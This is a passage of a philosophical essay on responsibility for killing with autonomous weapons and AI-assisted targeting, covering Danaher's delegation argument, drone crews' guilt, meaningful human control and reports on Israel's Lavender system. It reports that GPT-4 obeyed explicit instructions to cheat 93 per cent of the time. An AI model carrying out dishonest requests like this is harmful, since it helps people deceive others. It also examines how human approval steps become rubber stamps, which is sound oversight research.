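Danaher gives two reasons, both from the philosopher Lisa Tessman, for thinking that such conflicts are common. Values such as freedom, health and security seem to have no common scale, so a gain in one doesn't cancel a loss in another. People are also unique, so the doctor can't meet her obligation to one patient by treating another. Danaher adds that readers who doubt both claims can still accept his argument, because people will be troubled after choosing even if they are merely unsure whether they weighed the values correctly.

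Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that it wasn't tragic, which is comfortable until something reminds them of the truth. They can accept responsibility for it, which may make them better people but exposes them to guilt, and to blame from anyone who would have chosen differently. Or they can delegate the choice. Two farmers who can't agree on a fair division of a field can ask an arbitrator to divide it, and follow his decision without settling what fairness requires. But the people to whom a choice is delegated may suffer instead. Danaher's example is the moderators Facebook employs to look at disturbing material so that its users don't have to.

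Current machines don't suffer, so delegating a tragic choice to one could spare the doctor without burdening anyone else. This works only if we accept a responsibility gap, because if everyone still holds the doctor responsible for the machine's choice, she will feel as guilty as before. Danaher therefore thinks that, for some tragic choices, no human should have the duty to decide, and that it would then be illegitimate to blame anyone for the outcome.

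His conditions are that the machine is reliable and takes account of the competing values, that people openly discuss whether the choice really is tragic, and that they keep making enough hard choices themselves. He also grants that a lottery is sometimes good enough, as when three sailors on a sinking raft draw lots to decide who goes overboard. But a lottery would be a poor way to divide a budget among hospitals, because there are many considerations and they don't balance neatly.

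Some of Danaher's replies make the argument harder to extend to war. Critics object that programming a machine makes the sacrifice more obvious, because someone has to specify how much each value counts. Danaher answers that engineers can build a system that hides how it weighs them. Patients might tolerate that, but Sparrow wanted someone to be responsible for deaths in war partly because relatives are entitled to know why a person died, and a deliberately opaque weapon would prevent them from finding out.

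The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci applies the no-transfer claim to hospitals, objecting that people who delegate a choice to a machine keep all their responsibility for the result. If hospital managers would have been responsible for a budget they drew up themselves, he sees no reason why letting a machine draw it up should excuse them. Danaher replies that people may be blameless for delegating a choice even when they would have been to blame for making it themselves. He also thinks nobody should be blamed for a tragic choice, because it has no clearly right answer.

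That last reply doesn't cover dirty hands as Walzer understands them, because Walzer's leader has a right answer and is guilty for acting on it. It also gives us little reason to use the machine, since if the doctor doesn't deserve blame, we could stop blaming her. Danaher hopes that machines could be "the disruptive force we need" to change our habits of blame, so their main benefit would be to relieve people of guilt they never deserved.

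### Guilt in drone crews

There is some evidence that people who kill from a distance feel guilt that a machine could spare them. Drone crews are in no danger from the people they attack. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by staff at Chinese military hospitals, reviews research on the crews' mental health. Its main figure comes from a large American study by Nelson and colleagues, which found that 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) within 24 months. The review gives 10 to 18 per cent as typical of deployed combat troops.

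Distance may really protect operators, who don't fear for their own lives or see their friends blown apart. But the usual definition of PTSD requires exposure to threatened death or serious injury, so doctors may not diagnose it in someone who was never in danger, and operators may hide their symptoms. The review's main figure does not support its claim that operators have PTSD about as often as some combat troops, or more often.

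An older figure also suggests that drone crews suffer less. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, a 2016 study of a virtual shooting task, cites a US Air Force finding that 4 per cent of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of PTSD. The estimates for veterans of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan were 12 to 17 per cent. Screening for risk is not diagnosis, so we can't compare the 4 per cent with the 8.2 per cent to tell whether crews are getting worse.

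A comparison within the drone crews is more useful for Danaher's purposes. Some crews only watch, while others also strike. Xue and colleagues report that the crews who strike feel considerably more guilt and shame and brood more after missions, although rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ. Both groups see people die on their screens, so the additional guilt probably comes from having killed them. The reviewers call some of this evidence preliminary.

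Psychologists call lasting distress of this kind "moral injury". *Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on police officers, firefighters and paramedics, quotes a definition in which moral injury follows a *perceived* violation of deep moral beliefs, by oneself or by someone one trusted. So a pilot can suffer moral injury after an attack that wronged nobody, and another can commit murder and suffer none. Moral injury therefore shows that killing hurts many of the people who do it, but not that they are guilty.

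An army could relieve some of this distress without replacing anyone. Crews typically work twelve-hour shifts for weeks or months, sleep badly and lack the company that soldiers in the field have. But better shifts wouldn't help a pilot who has watched a man for days and then killed him. Using an autonomous aircraft for the attack would mean nobody had to do that, which is an advantage if the guilt is undeserved.

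### Blanks for the firing squad

Walzer uses firing squads to test whether it is good to relieve someone of guilt. In some squads, some of the men unknowingly fire blanks. He first supposes that the execution isn't wrong. The men would still feel guilty, because the inhibition against killing is so strong. If uncertainty about who fired the fatal shot makes them feel better, he thinks we can only rejoice, because fewer innocent men will suffer. The blanks aren't meant to remove responsibility, and in this case there is no wrong to be responsible for.

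He then imagines a man who believes that capital punishment is wrong, or that this prisoner is innocent, but who joins the squad for some overriding political or moral reason. If the blanks comfort him, Walzer says, his belief was not morally serious. A man who took his belief seriously would know that he was guilty whichever rifle he had, because he had agreed to take part.

Walzer may be a little hard on the second man. A sleeping pill might also comfort him, and taking one wouldn't show that he had stopped believing the prisoner innocent. It would be more revealing if he concluded from the blanks that he owed the prisoner's family nothing. The relief is harmless unless it changes his mind about what he has done.

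Whether a killing by machine resembles the first case or the second depends on who dies. When the colonel's aircraft kills soldiers on their way to attack the town, the killing wrongs nobody on Walzer's view, and we should be glad if nobody feels guilty about it. If a leader deliberately sends machines to kill civilians in a supreme emergency, he is in the second man's position, and any comfort he takes in not having sent pilots is a bad sign. The deaths of the family living beside the ammunition store fall in between. If they leave a moral remainder, the commander needn't torment herself, but she must remember that she owes the family's relatives something.

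The comparison also shows that a machine can relieve the people who would have carried out a killing, but not the person who orders it. Blanks help the marksmen because each can truthfully say that he may not have killed the prisoner, but they don't help the officer who assembled the squad and gave the order to fire. When an autonomous aircraft replaces pilots, they have no need of such comfort because they haven't killed anyone, but an officer still gives the order.

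This suggests a better version of Danaher's argument as applied to war. If a justified attack has to wrong somebody, it is better for fewer people to have taken part in it, just as it would be better for fewer people to be hurt carrying it out. That is a good reason to spare the pilot from taking part, but it doesn't justify the commander in feeling innocent. If she feels innocent, she has persuaded herself that the choice wasn't tragic, which Danaher thinks is the least attractive way of coping.

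Danaher might answer that the commander could delegate the decision to attack the ammunition store as well as the flying, and follow the machine's answer as the farmers follow the arbitrator's. But both farmers chose the arbitrator, and either of them can ask him for his reasons. Patients might also agree to a triage system in advance, because any of them could be the one it saves. The commander's machine would decide whether to risk the lives of the family beside the ammunition store, but only her side would have chosen it. The family never agreed to it and had nothing to gain from it.

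### Agent-regret

Sometimes a commander has good reason to think she did nothing wrong. Suppose an autonomous aircraft has passed demanding tests, and she uses it exactly as its designers advised, for an important purpose. It mistakes a farmer carrying a length of pipe for a soldier with a rocket launcher and kills him. Nobody was careless, but the farmer still had a right not to be killed, and the attack wronged him.

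In his 1976 essay "Moral Luck", Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who hears about it will be sorry, but the driver will feel something else because he did it, which Williams called *agent-regret*. Other people will rightly try to console the driver and tell him that he wasn't to blame. But Williams noticed that we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

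Agent-regret differs from remorse because the person who feels it needn't have done anything wrong. It also differs from the "tragic remorse" that de Wijze recommends to leaders with dirty hands, who chose to violate someone's rights. Agent-regret fits the commander fairly well. If another commander sent an identical aircraft over the next valley and it harmed no civilians, the two would be equally blameless, but only the commander whose aircraft killed the farmer would have reason to write to his family. She should tell them what she knows about how he died, press her government to compensate them, and find out whether the aircraft would make the same mistake again.

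In *Moral Responsibility, Technology, and Experiences of the Tragic* (2010), Mark Coeckelbergh makes a similar case about engineering disasters. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in 2010, people looked for individuals or companies to hold fully responsible. Coeckelbergh objects that people who work with complicated technology seldom fully control it or know everything it will do, and he draws on Kierkegaard for an account of responsibility that allows for tragedy. With such an account, the commander could say she is partly responsible for the death without claiming that she could have prevented it, though it would be a bad excuse for an engineer who ignored a warning.

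Unlike the lorry driver, who didn't expect to hit anyone, a commander who uses a weapon hundreds of times may know roughly how many farmers it will kill. If tests show that it mistakenly kills one farmer in every 500 missions and she orders 1,000, she should expect about two such deaths. She doesn't know who will die, but she has accepted their deaths as a consequence of the campaign. She needs to justify that decision, and it would be evasive to describe each death as bad luck.

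Danaher suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people harmed by delegated choices without making any individual liable. Such a fund would be a good way to pay the farmer's family promptly. But it would deal only with legal liability, and according to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, Danaher tends to focus more on moral responsibility. The family would have money but nobody to tell them why the farmer died. If the commander accepted Danaher's advice that the choice was not hers to bear, she might not think to visit them.

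### Reluctance and moral skill

Guilt also benefits other people when it makes officials hesitate. In his 1978 essay "Politics and Moral Character", Williams argued that only politicians who are reluctant to do wrong when it is really necessary have much chance of avoiding it when it isn't. A minister who has no trouble ordering a justified deception will probably order the next one just as easily, with little concern for whether it is justified.

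Williams thinks the victims have a real complaint, so a politician can know exactly why he is reluctant and remain reluctant. Hare's case for useful guilt, by contrast, depends on the politician misunderstanding why he feels guilty.

The argument is a problem for Danaher because somebody has to decide which choices are tragic enough to give to a machine. Suppose a general may use autonomous aircraft near houses only when it is necessary. If he no longer feels guilty about the attacks, he is likely to judge more and more of them necessary. Danaher wants open deliberation before anyone delegates a choice, but the people deliberating would still need the reluctance that delegation was supposed to make unnecessary.

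An engineer might propose building a reluctance to kill into the machine, for example by programming it not to attack anything within 200 metres of an occupied house. This would be a useful safeguard, because the limit would still hold when an officer's scruples might have weakened after a week without sleep. But somebody could change the limit to 50 metres in an afternoon, and whether they did would depend on how much they minded killing the people in the house.

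Reluctance can also do harm. A leader may be so horrified by an attack that he lets a town fall, and Weber's suffering politician may be so impressed by his own anguish that he forgets to ask whether he was right. Williams's argument shows at most that we should want some reluctance in the people who decide when to use violence. The ground crew and the pilot perhaps don't need it, except that they are sometimes the only people left who might refuse an unlawful order.

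The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people develop moral judgement by practice, so they may lose it if they hand their decisions to machines. Danaher accepts this as a drawback of delegation. He also worries that people who have stopped exercising their judgement will go on to delegate choices that aren't tragic. He proposes delegating sparingly, so that people still have enough hard choices to practise on.

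How much practice an army would lose depends on which choices it automates. Very few officers face a supreme emergency, so letting machines decide those would take away very little experience. Officers learn mostly from ordinary decisions, such as whether a man digging beside a road at night is burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. Armies have much more reason to automate these because there are so many. An army could therefore reserve the most terrible decisions for people while removing the experience that would have prepared them to decide well.

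Training might replace some of it, as simulators do for airline pilots. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler recommends going beyond compliance with rules and teaching officers practical wisdom, partly through the example of people who have used force with integrity. But an officer who makes a mistake in an exercise doesn't have to meet a victim's family.

### Machines as moral insulation

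Lukas Filler agrees with Danaher that machines can make violent choices easier to bear, but he considers this their chief danger. The software gathers data, classifies a person, calculates a confidence level and recommends an attack. Everyone involved can think of himself as a technician, and the commander can tell herself that she only accepted a risk the system had certified. Filler calls this "moral insulation", but he doesn't think any responsibility disappears. He opens with Admiral Hyman Rickover, who told a congressional committee in 1961 that a person who delegates responsibility still has it.

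Danaher discusses a similar objection about companies. In 2017, reporters found that Facebook's advertising system let advertisers reach people interested in antisemitic topics. Facebook promised to change its practices but pointed to the complexity of its algorithm and denied responsibility, although it had profited from the advertisements. Some philosophers call this *agency laundering*. Danaher replies that nothing of value is lost if the choice was tragic and nobody ought to have been responsible for it. He concedes that unscrupulous people would call their choices tragic to escape blame. This is a serious concession when those people command armies and can classify the evidence.

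*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether delegation protects people from blame. The economists put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points equally, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving 9 each to himself and a second player and 1 each to the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second player. One of the two who stood to lose could then pay a point to take up to seven points from the others. The economists treated these deductions as a measure of blame. In a separate version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair division 40 per cent of the time.

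| How the unfair division came about | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first player delegated, and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The first player chose it, in the version with the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The first player delegated to the die, which selected it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

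The main version had 144 participants and the version with the die had 132. Delegating to a person cut the first player's punishment by more than two-thirds, and delegating to the die cut it by about a third. The players seem to have expected this, since only 17 per cent of first players delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56 per cent when punishment was possible. In another version, 96 people played ten rounds. The victims never learned to punish delegators more, and delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

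These results are about whom people blame, and people may blame the wrong person. A first player who delegated didn't ask for the unfair division and couldn't be sure of getting it, so he perhaps deserved somewhat less blame than one who chose it. His position differs from that of a minister who orders a general to bomb families. The version with the die is closer to an autonomous weapon, because a die can't deserve blame. It suggests that a commander who sends a machine would escape some of the blame, but perhaps less than one who sends a subordinate. A machine that seems to make decisions might draw more blame away from her than a die would.

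Delegation may also change how people behave. Nils Köbis and colleagues investigated this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development summarizes the main results in a press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some reported it themselves, and others had a machine report it, using different kinds of instructions.

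| How participants reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose an honest or dishonest player's data to train the machine | About half |
| Set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

People cheated most when they could ask for profit without mentioning a lie. The researchers also asked people to write instructions for a human or a language model, and found only some evidence that they were more dishonest with the model. The two kinds of agent differed more in how often they obeyed. When an instruction plainly asked for full cheating, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time. In a game about evading tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The humans mostly refused even though they could earn a bonus by complying.

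The language models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. An explicit ban on cheating in the user's own instructions worked better than the other safeguards the researchers tried. Delegating to machines does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, an experiment published in 2022, found that people who delegated cooperated more in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Giving a machine fixed instructions may help people stick to a decision, whether it is good or bad.

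None of these numbers is a reliable guide to rates of unlawful killing. A victim in the Zurich experiment lost about ten dollars, and the people who lied about a die were cheating researchers who expected some of them to do it. Most people are much more reluctant to kill than to do either of these things. Soldiers are also trained, supervised and subject to military courts. But a commander may be under far more pressure than a student who wants a few more dollars, and may never see the people she harms. Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s are somewhat more relevant, since his participants believed that they were hurting someone. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* recounts his finding that they obeyed orders less readily when the victim was nearer.

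The studies of money and lying are better evidence about which arrangements tempt people. They support a rule that a commander should state exactly what a machine may attack, since "clear the valley quickly" is as conveniently vague as asking for profit. They also make sparing pilots guilt look riskier, because a pilot who might suffer after an unlawful attack might also refuse to carry it out, while a machine that never suffers may never refuse.

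Filler thinks the distress of killing should remain for a similar reason. He calls moral injury a signal that violence is still grave, and says it has historically restrained the use of force. But it often affects people who can't end the violence. The minister who could end a campaign may never see the footage that keeps the pilot awake. If armies want guilt to restrain them, they should show the footage to the minister and spare the pilot as much as they can. It would be hard to justify keeping human pilots merely so that their suffering could serve as a warning to others.

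### Refusing a more accurate weapon

Filler also warns commanders against keeping their consciences clean when doing so harms other people. Suppose a commander can choose targets through a familiar human process or an AI-enabled one that is more precise and tightly constrained but less proven. If she knowingly uses the human process and more civilians die, Filler says that she has accepted avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety", and that this may also be a form of dirty hands.

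On the definition used so far, her hands are dirty only if refusing was right. If she has good evidence that the new system would kill fewer civilians and nothing else counts against it, she ought to use it, and refusing is an ordinary wrong. Her wish to avoid feeling responsible for a machine's mistakes doesn't justify the extra deaths. She is like the commander who orders the pilot to bomb from high up when a low attack would probably spare the family.

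Usually she won't be sure, because "less proven" means the tests may be misleading. Suppose the human process kills 10 civilians in every 100 strikes. The new system killed 4 per 100 in tests, but it will kill 100 per 100 if the tests misrepresent the battlefield. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of this, she should expect the new system to kill 8.8 civilians per 100 strikes, fewer than the human process. At 10 per cent, the expected number rises to 13.6. If she considers only civilian deaths, she should be indifferent at 6.25 per cent. Filler says that a simpler system may be preferable to a more advanced one that nobody can understand, and this calculation shows how he can hold both views.

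If she refuses because the risk is too high, she is trying to protect civilians, and her hands are no dirtier than those of a commander whose careful attack kills people nearby. She should then arrange better tests, so that ignorance doesn't excuse her indefinitely.

The refusal is harder to live with for someone who accepts the human-decision claim. Filler accepts something like it, since he thinks the authority to kill must remain human partly for the sake of dignity. In the earlier example of the 1,000 surrendering soldiers, human troops would mistakenly shoot fifteen more than autonomous weapons would. A commander might still refuse to use the machines because she believes only a human may decide to kill. If she is right, she has done what she ought to have done, and those fifteen people have died because of it. She would owe their families an explanation of why a human decision was worth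 more than their lives.

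## Does a human approval step keep responsibility with a human?

An army might try to use a machine's accuracy while leaving the decision to a human. Software searches the intelligence and recommends targets, and no strike goes ahead until an officer approves it. In principle, this should satisfy both people who want someone to be responsible and people who want a human to decide, because a named officer chooses to kill each target and others can ask her why. Whether it does so in practice depends on what she can do before she approves. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes a description of the worst case, a person whose whole task is "pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

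### What an approver needs

An approval is the officer's own decision only if she has the relevant information, enough time to consider it, the competence to judge it, a real power to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. When one of these is missing, she still bears some kinds of responsibility but not others.

| What she lacks | What fails | Who may be at fault instead |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Blame, because she could not know the target was wrong; she also can't tell the relatives why the army chose it | Whoever withheld the evidence or designed a display that left it out |
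| Time | Blame for any error that nobody could notice so quickly | Whoever set the pace |
| Competence | Responsibility for the task, which nobody should have given her | Whoever appointed and trained her |
| Power to refuse | Blame, and perhaps even causal responsibility, if the strike would go ahead whatever she said | Whoever could have stopped it |
| Freedom from penalty | Some of the blame, depending on how heavy the penalty is | Whoever would impose it |

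The table omits liability because an officer can still be liable when all five failures occur. An army can court-martial an officer who had no information, no time, no training and no power to refuse. Because she signed the form, the army may appear to have found the person responsible.

Some of these excuses are weaker than they sound. If the officer had the file and didn't open it, her ignorance is her own fault. A lost promotion doesn't excuse approving an attack on what she believes is a family home. But she can lack information she needs even when the screen is full. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2023 paper mainly about road traffic, notes that the way a system presents information can bias the person deciding. For example, a display that turns conflicting reports into a single score hides the conflict she needed to see.

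*Crisis Governance at the Joints* cites a slightly different list of what effective oversight requires: causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control matters because an officer at the end of a long shift may know what to look for but be unable to concentrate on it. Fitting intentions matter because an officer could have everything in the table but not care whom she kills. Her approval would then be entirely her own decision, and she would be to blame for it.

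An officer who lacks what she needs may also be at fault for accepting the job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an airline pilot whose collision-avoidance system takes over in an emergency. Before he flies, he ought to check that the equipment will let him do what he should, or have someone check it for him. If he skips this and the system later prevents him from avoiding a crash, we can trace his responsibility back to the skipped check. But he must also rely on engineers and inspectors, so sometimes the fault is theirs. Designers of such systems have a duty to make them reasonably easy to check.

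### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners first used the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate on autonomous weapons because requiring only a human presence seemed too low a standard. UN negotiators have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither phrase is specific enough for an engineer to know what to build. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, tried to supply the missing theory of what such control requires.

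Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their actions. The process that leads to the action must be able to respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. An agoraphobic may see the reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour, but his phobia stops him from acting on it. Someone under hypnosis may respond to reasons, but the reasons are the hypnotist's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people who use it as one decision-making process and set two similar conditions for it.

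*Tracking* requires the process to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. A correct answer meets this requirement only if the process would have given a different answer had the facts been different. In one example, an algorithm that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly in fact relied on the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

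*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose software recommends bombing a flat because a fighter's phone has spent three nights there. An officer approves the strike, and it kills a mechanic who bought the phone the week before. The officer's reason for the strike is that the man is a fighter. But the software would have made the same recommendation whoever was carrying the phone, so it couldn't respond to the fact that he wasn't one.

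But the tracking condition applies to the officer and the software together. If she had sent a drone to look, and would have called off the attack on seeing a stranger, the process might have tracked the commander's reason even though the software did not. If she only confirmed that the address existed, her approval did not make the process track that reason any better.

The strike may fail the tracing condition too. The engineer knows that phones change hands, but assumes that officers check who is carrying them and that the strikes are none of his business. The officer knows that people will hold her responsible, but thinks the software has already confirmed the man's identity. Each understands half of what the condition requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that such a case arguably involves a responsibility gap.

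Somebody may still be to blame for the mechanic's death. The engineer could have warned the officer, she could have asked him how the software worked, and somebody put her in the job without teaching her. If any of them was careless, we can blame that person. But nobody was well placed to prevent the death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would agree that this matters, since they say that tracing is meant to do much more than find someone to blame after an accident.

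They argue that an approval step is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for meaningful control. They reject the view that a person must initiate each attack shortly before it happens, because a commander who understands a weapon well and limits where it operates can control it from a distance. However, they doubt that many commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough. Before using one, a general would have to consider, among other things, how well it can comply with the law in that location, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with it.

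Someone who accepts the human-decision claim will therefore want more than meaningful control, because a weapon can be under such control even when no human has chosen the person it kills. Meaningful control also doesn't make a killing right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. She has meaningful control over the weapon and is guilty of the attack.

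*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter view, on which a system must track the reasons people ought to act on, not just the ones they do act on. The unlawful commander would then lack meaningful control, which would be a strange result for a theory of responsibility, because the weapon did exactly what she wanted. The paper also makes a point that is more useful here, that a system can perfectly track the reasons nearest to it and still fail to track more distant ones. For example, software might give a reviewer the list she asked for, of every man above a certain suspicion score, although the purpose of the campaign was to stop people who were fighting.

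### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think armies should stop aiming at control. The enemy can jam the radio link that a supervisor depends on, and an army that waits for a person to approve every step loses the speed it bought the machine for. It seems paradoxical to them to build an autonomous system and then restrict its autonomy until a human can control it.

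Their alternative is based on mission command, which many Western armies trace to Prussia. A commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and how much risk she will accept, and leaves her subordinates to work out how to do it. Hepworth and colleagues propose that she command machines in the same way. They took the term "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed that commanders set out in advance what a machine may do in various situations, much as patients leave instructions about their medical care.

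Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a driverless vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the one that goes partly under trees. She tells it to put concealment before speed and to consult her about any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round it adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for guidance doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. It is already partway along the detour when the commander learns of this and approves.

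This is a sensible way to run an ambulance but would be a bad way to run a weapon, because approval that arrives after a strike can't help the people killed. If a commander loses contact with an armed vehicle, its limits should become stricter, so that it attacks nobody until it can reach her again.

A human subordinate might also notice that the commander's purpose was unlawful and refuse to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the main principles of mission command, doesn't apply to machines. They want to secure accountability across the whole military unit, through its rules and shared norms. Thompson's objection to blaming only the organisation applies here too, because a unit can be accountable as a whole without anyone finding out which member was careless.

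The proposal does have an advantage when software recommends the targets. Australian military doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has, and she doesn't lose them when others carry out her orders. This directs attention to whoever decided how suspicious a person must look before the software recommends him as a target, and how long a reviewer may spend on him, rather than to the officer who presses "approve".

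### What is known about Lavender

The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) described such a system in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked with software that generated targets. They said the army had a program called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied on it almost completely, and gave officers sweeping permission to adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

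One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The officers knew that the army regarded about one marking in ten as an error. They also said the army usually attacked these men at home at night, with their families present, because they were easier to find there.

The two outlets shared the six officers' accounts with the Guardian, which published its own report on them. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* quotes one officer as saying he "had zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off. After the attack, another officer said, superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. Ynetnews adds that the error rate came from a random sample,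 from which the intelligence unit concluded that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate. The army then approved Lavender for extensive use.

If the sample was representative, the software marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people by mistake, although the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. Checking that a target was male would have caught women marked by mistake, but not men. If the officers' account is right, these reviewers lacked the time and information to decide for themselves, and the shouting suggests that refusing was not easy.

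The Israeli army denied much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike using the information they have beforehand.

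The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the statement mostly describes what the directives require, whereas the officers described what people did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) similarly notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But the accounts do conflict on whether the software predicts who is a militant, and on that point there is independent evidence against the army.

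Human Rights Watch (2024) found a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the army first used it in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The tool starts from people the army already suspects, learns what they have in common, and looks for others like them.

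A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the unit's commander, suggests that such a tool might look for signs such as being in a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phone or address. Civilians who have fled their homes also change phones and addresses, so a rating based on these signs could fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, as the algorithm that looked for snow did.

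It is therefore fairly well established that the army developed software that scores people by how likely they are to be militants. The twenty seconds and the sweeping permission are allegations by anonymous officers with first-hand knowledge. Their testimony is serious evidence, but confirming it would require the army's records. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, says that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy.

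Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used Lavender or the three other tools it examined. It found more support for the reported functions of some tools than for those of others.

| Tool | What it reportedly does | Evidence apart from anonymous officers |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Scores people by suspected membership of an armed group | The presentation and Sariel's book; the army acknowledges a database |
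| The Gospel | Lists buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected militants | Articles on the army's own website, one of which names it |
| Where's Daddy? | Alerts operators when a marked person enters a place, often a family home | Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does this, but no further details |
| Evacuation monitor | Uses phone signals to estimate how many people have left each of 620 areas | Journalists saw it at an army command centre; Human Rights Watch found similar data online, apparently published by mistake |

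The evacuation monitor can affect whether an approval is informed, even though it doesn't choose targets. A commander deciding whether a strike will kill too many civilians needs to know how many are there. The data Human Rights Watch found included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census, and phone signals are a poor guide to how many people are in a place where they can't charge their phones. A conscientious commander could therefore approve a strike on an area that wrongly appeared nearly empty.

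There is reason for concern beyond Gaza. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, published in November 2026, says that AI-enabled targeting in recent conflicts has greatly shortened the time between collecting data and acting on it, often with limited human oversight. This is a general judgement about several conflicts. To test it for a particular army, we would want to know how long its reviewers had to decide, how many recommendations they refused, and what happened to the reviewers who refused most.

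### Deference to machine advice

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may simply agree with the software. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which participants in a simulation looked at pictures, judged whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and decided whether to kill. A robot then gave its own opinion, and participants could change their minds. The robot disagreed at random, but participants reversed their decision in most of those cases, which made them considerably less accurate.

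Nobody died in the simulation, so the participants had less reason to be careful than an officer with a real target, but nobody was pressing them to hurry. Human Rights Watch cites broader research on "automation bias", in which people keep trusting a system's output even when other information contradicts it.

Deferring to a machine can be sensible. If the software is right nine times in ten and an officer looking at the same blurred picture is right seven times in ten, she will usually do better to follow it. But a review is useful only when the reviewer correctly disagrees with the software. If she always follows it, she will be right nine times in ten but catch none of its mistakes.

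Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that American military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed the machines than in one where machines directed the humans. An approval step may hide which arrangement an army has. An officer ranks above the software and can overrule it, but if she checks only that the target is male before approving, the software is directing her.

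An army could have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's score, and show them the evidence against each recommendation as well as the evidence for it. This would probably help more than telling them to be suspicious, which wouldn't solve the problem because people who trust a good system too little lose its benefits and give themselves more work. But both measures take time, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* refers to older research showing that automation can increase people's mental work, since they must also interpret and monitor the machine. An army that introduces software to save its reviewers' time may underestimate how much time they need.

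### A thousand recommendations

Suppose that software recommends 1,000 people as targets and 100 of them are civilians. A reviewer spends 20 seconds on each recommendation. She catches 30 of the 100 mistakes and approves everyone else. If she spent ten minutes on each, she would catch 90.

| Time on each recommendation | Total review time | Mistakes caught | Mistakes approved | Share of approved targets who are civilians |
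|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 30 | 70 | 7.2% |
| Ten minutes | 167 hours | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |

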